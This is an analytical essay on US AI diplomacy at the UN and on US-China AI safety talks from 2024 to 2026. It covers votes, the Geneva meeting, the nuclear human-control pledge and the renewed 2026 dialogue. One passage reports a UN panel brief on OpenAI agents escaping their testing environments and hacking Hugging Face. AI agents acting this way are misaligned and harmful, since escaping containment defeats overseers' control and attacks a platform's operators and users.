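This was a partial success for Center's method. Within five months of his February talk, the United States and China had each backed the other's resolution. But China had also built its resolution around development, the theme that made the American one popular with poorer countries. By using that theme to widen the coalition, the United States had moved the discussion to a subject on which China had been courting support for years.

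### Washington leaves the widest circle

The experts' proposals went ahead despite American doubts. In September 2024, governments committed to a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly set both up by consensus in August 2025, after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. By then Donald Trump was president again. At a Security Council debate on 24 September, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Laura Caroli and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, note that the United States was the only country to push back and was absent when the dialogue opened the next day.

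Caroli and Mande see a sharp break with Biden's diplomacy and even with Trump's first term, when Washington had endorsed international principles on AI. The confidential 2024 paper makes the break look somewhat smaller, since Biden's officials also opposed new UN bodies and did not want the UN at the center. But they thought broad agreement was worth months of negotiation, and the new administration largely did not. The day before Kratsios spoke, however, Trump himself proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and said the UN could play a "constructive" role, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

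In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian expert. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did China and Russia. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to Newsday. She said the administration would work with "like-minded nations" instead, so in Center's terms the United States had given up the widest circle and kept the smaller ones.

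The panel reports on evidence and cannot dictate anything. Two of its members are American. By September it was publishing briefs, including one on how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. This work weakens the 2024 argument that such a panel might be counterproductive, though it remains unclear whether the members can agree on harder questions. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had judged the new bodies "mostly powerless", but allowed that their norms could still matter.

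Countries continued to discuss AI at the United Nations despite the American absence. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Kratsios warned the Security Council that month that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".

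The consensus of 2024 has since broken down among other countries too. In late November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored the draft, which the full Assembly was due to consider in December.

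The Russian draft, like the American resolution, leaves out military uses. It also states that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which is almost word for word what the United States wrote in 2024. Western governments voted against the draft even though it contained their own language. Russia and North Korea can probably sponsor this language because it is too general to constrain them, though the norm may instead have spread remarkably well. Center's method ran the risk of such general language from the start, because it accepted less precise wording to win the support of more countries.

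### Two offers to poorer countries

The United States now mainly offers developing countries its technology. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that Washington would help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure, and a presidential order that July had made it a goal to spread American technology and standards worldwide. The idea is that whoever supplies the chips and models sets the rules in practice, regardless of what the UN agrees. A country that accepts gets working systems, probably the best available, but it has little say over the terms and depends on a supplier whose export policy can change.

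China offers developing countries technology and a say in AI governance. Its diplomats say that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", and they present American export controls as barriers to development. They have worked closely with the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. This appeal requires little of China and serves its interests, because rules that need broad international agreement would dilute American influence.

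China's offer appears more popular in UN votes, but those votes are a poor guide to what countries will do. More than 140 governments sponsored its 2024 resolution, while only 29 had joined its new World AI Cooperation Organization when it launched in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. A government can also accept both offers, voting with China at the UN while buying American computing. The approach of 2024 suited such countries better than either offer does now, because it promised poorer states help with AI and a part in writing the principles. Its weakness was that the promised help had no budget.

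## Why he wanted talks with China during the competition

China's support for the 2024 UN resolution committed it to very little, and the hardest questions about AI risk mostly concern the United States and China, which build the most powerful systems. Center's public case for discussing those questions with China is only a few sentences long. At the *Foreign Policy* event in February 2024, he said that "Chinese-backed companies are developing powerful AI systems" and that the United States, China and every other country had an interest in "a shared sense and framework for how to manage the risks". According to Nextgov, he thought this was possible despite sanctions and political tensions.

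### An argument that doesn't need trust

The argument seems to be that each government gains if the other country's developers are careful, even if the two governments dislike and distrust each other. China has powerful AI, so precautions that only Americans and their allies take would leave much of the danger unaddressed. An accident with a Chinese model, or a criminal's misuse of one, could hurt Americans, and an American model could hurt people in China.

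In Nextgov's report, Center doesn't say which risks he had in mind with China. He doesn't mention accidents, though he does discuss misuse in connection with the G7. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a commentary from two years later, supplies the missing explanation that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

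The talks Center proposed would require little of either side. The two governments would compare how they understand the risks and look for common ways to manage them. Center did not ask either country to slow down, Washington to lift its export controls, or Beijing to give up its ambition to lead. He spoke of managing risks "as these systems are developed and deployed", which assumes that development will continue. His case for talks is therefore consistent with his 2019 premise, because a government can try to stay ahead in AI and still want its rival's laboratories to test their models properly. However, the report does not mention a slowdown, so it does not show that he considered one and rejected it.

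But some precautions take time. Testing a model for three months before release delays it by three months, and each government would prefer the other's companies to bear that delay. A framework that slows nobody down may have to leave out some of the most useful measures.

The two governments do not share every risk. If one uses AI to attack the other's computer networks, it intends the harm. Center's argument is therefore much stronger for accidents and for misuse by criminals or terrorists than for what the two governments might do to each other.

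### One meeting in Geneva, two accounts

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 that their governments' experts should meet about the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Center led the American delegation with Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. The White House announced the talks as an exchange of views on how each government understands and tries to address the risks.

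The Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers export controls on advanced chips. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defense ministry. China may have seen the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States, since it chose a regional diplomat to lead while Washington sent two technology specialists.

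Each government then published its own account. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. It also called open lines of communication an important part of "responsibly managing competition". The Chinese foreign ministry's account, translated by the blog Geopolitechs, omits the concern about Chinese misuse. It records China's "stern stance" against American restrictions on its AI industry, which the White House didn't mention.

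The two sides also disagreed about where the talks should lead. The Americans wanted to build global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, the language of their own UN resolution. The Chinese wanted the United Nations to have the leading role, and listed global governance among the subjects of the meeting. Both acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, but they issued no joint statement and announced no agreement. Geopolitechs judged that the meeting produced "very limited consensus" and no material outcome.

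By the standard Center had set in February, the meeting was a start but hardly a shared framework. Manoj Harjani, in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), was more positive, because neither side had aimed at a tangible result and the meeting set a precedent. He also warned that the two governments could not fully separate AI from the rest of their relationship, and that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. Neither government quoted Center, so the public accounts don't show how he made his case at the meeting.

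### Agreement on nuclear weapons, then a freeze

Harjani suggested human control over nuclear weapons as the next subject. That same month, an American official had urged China to match the commitment to such control that the United States made in 2022. In 2021, NSCAI's commissioners had recommended seeking such a promise. Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

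The promise covered only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, though journalists sometimes describe it too broadly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), for example, reports that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. Command and control also includes the systems that detect an attack and pass on orders. A president could keep the final decision and still rely on an AI system's warning that missiles were on their way, so the promise leaves much of the danger in place. It also required nothing new of the United States, and neither leader announced a way to check that the other was complying.

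China may have given up slightly more. It had about 500 warheads in January 2024, according to an estimate Harjani cites, compared with 3,708 in the American arsenal. A country with fewer weapons has more reason to fear losing them in a surprise attack, so it may also have more reason to automate its response.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the agreement "a breaking of the seal", meaning it proved the two countries could act together on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with leading to a later agreement, while the commentary on Trump and Xi counts the earlier dialogues as failures. Geneva probably helped a little, though the nuclear question predated it. No source shows that Center worked on the statement.

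Sullivan says he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found the team "far more laissez-faire" about AI and not very interested. Official talks on AI safety stopped for about two years after Geneva, while unofficial ones continued. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American experts, including the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, met in Dubai to discuss how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Such meetings can give officials a common vocabulary but can't commit a government to anything.

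### The talks resume in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed this a few days later (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). By then, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws in software that experts had missed for decades, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks. Chinese developers seemed likely to have comparable models soon. These developments made it much easier for an administration to accept Center's claim that rivals share these risks.

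After a second summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents, but they could not agree on what to call either. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House had said both sides agreed to adopt Trump's term.

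More seriously, nobody has explained when to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A government might hesitate to report that one of its companies had lost control of a model, because the report would also reveal what the model could do. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. This gives defense officials a part in reducing the risk of a crisis, though not necessarily in the AI dialogue.

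Bessent described the plan in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. They would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The plan involved no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The plan is close to what Center proposed in 2024, although no source shows that Bessent took it from him.

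The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but how far is unclear. In the same interview, Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the first phrase covers many decisions that the second does not.

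China's official news agency gave a vaguer account. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but it mentions no agreement on military AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

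The new dialogue was supposed to meet in November, but as of early December no session separate from the summit has been reported. The two governments have named the talks and listed their subjects, but have published no results. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), calls the arrangements a good first step. He points out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would be harder to negotiate, because the requirements might delay companies.

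### Whether the language of a race gets in the way

Some critics would say that Center's approach undermines itself. If officials keep telling the public that falling behind China would be a disaster, any precaution that takes time looks like a concession to Beijing. Chinese officials have reason to see American safety proposals as attempts to hold their country back, and the companies building AI can cite the race when they ask for public money and lighter regulation. On this view, talks held in the name of "managing competition" can only produce agreements that require neither side to give anything up.

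Trump's statements support part of this. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he said he opposed strong regulation and would not allow it. China's protest at Geneva shows that Beijing connects safety talks with the export controls. Washington tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, restricting Chinese access to advanced chips even in data centers abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new restrictions as a threat to the improvement in relations.

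Some companies benefit from the idea of a race with China, though the evidence does not show that they are the reason officials believe in it. Several of NSCAI's commissioners came from companies that stood to gain from the spending the commission recommended. But American companies have also lost business because of the competition. Nvidia, for example, can sell China no chip more advanced than its second-tier H200, and only under license.

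A defender of Center's position would reply that the competition exists whatever anyone calls it. Beijing wants to lead in AI, and Chinese companies would keep building models even if American officials chose gentler words. Diplomats can only look for agreements that both rivals would accept despite their competition. Rivals have cooperated this way before, including the German and Soviet armies in the 1920s, although their cooperation also strengthened a future enemy. Exchanging methods for testing models carries a similar but smaller risk. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say safety talks can benefit Washington by revealing China's advances and vulnerabilities.

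The history of the talks mostly supports this reply. Biden and Xi reached their nuclear agreement while American chip controls were in force, and Trump and Xi kept talking in the week those controls became stricter. The two-year freeze supports the critics less than it first appears to, because Sullivan blamed it on the new administration's relaxed view of AI, not its rivalry with China. The administration changed its mind when the models became more dangerous, although the rivalry was just as intense in May 2026. Officials' fear of the technology seems to have mattered more than their language about China.

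But the critics have a good case about the content of the agreements. Two and a half years of on-and-off diplomacy have produced promises to keep humans in control, a channel without published rules, and a plan to compare testing methods. None of these requires a developer in either country to delay a model. Center never asked for such delays, so the results don't contradict him, but they suggest that his kind of diplomacy will struggle if managing the risks requires slower development.

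Bessent has also made the talks sound conditional on an American lead. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he says the two countries can have this discussion because the United States is "in the lead". Center's argument had no such condition, since an accident is just as dangerous whichever country is ahead. If Washington will talk only while it has a comfortable lead, it may stop talking as Chinese models catch up, which is when accidents and misuse involving those models would threaten Americans most.
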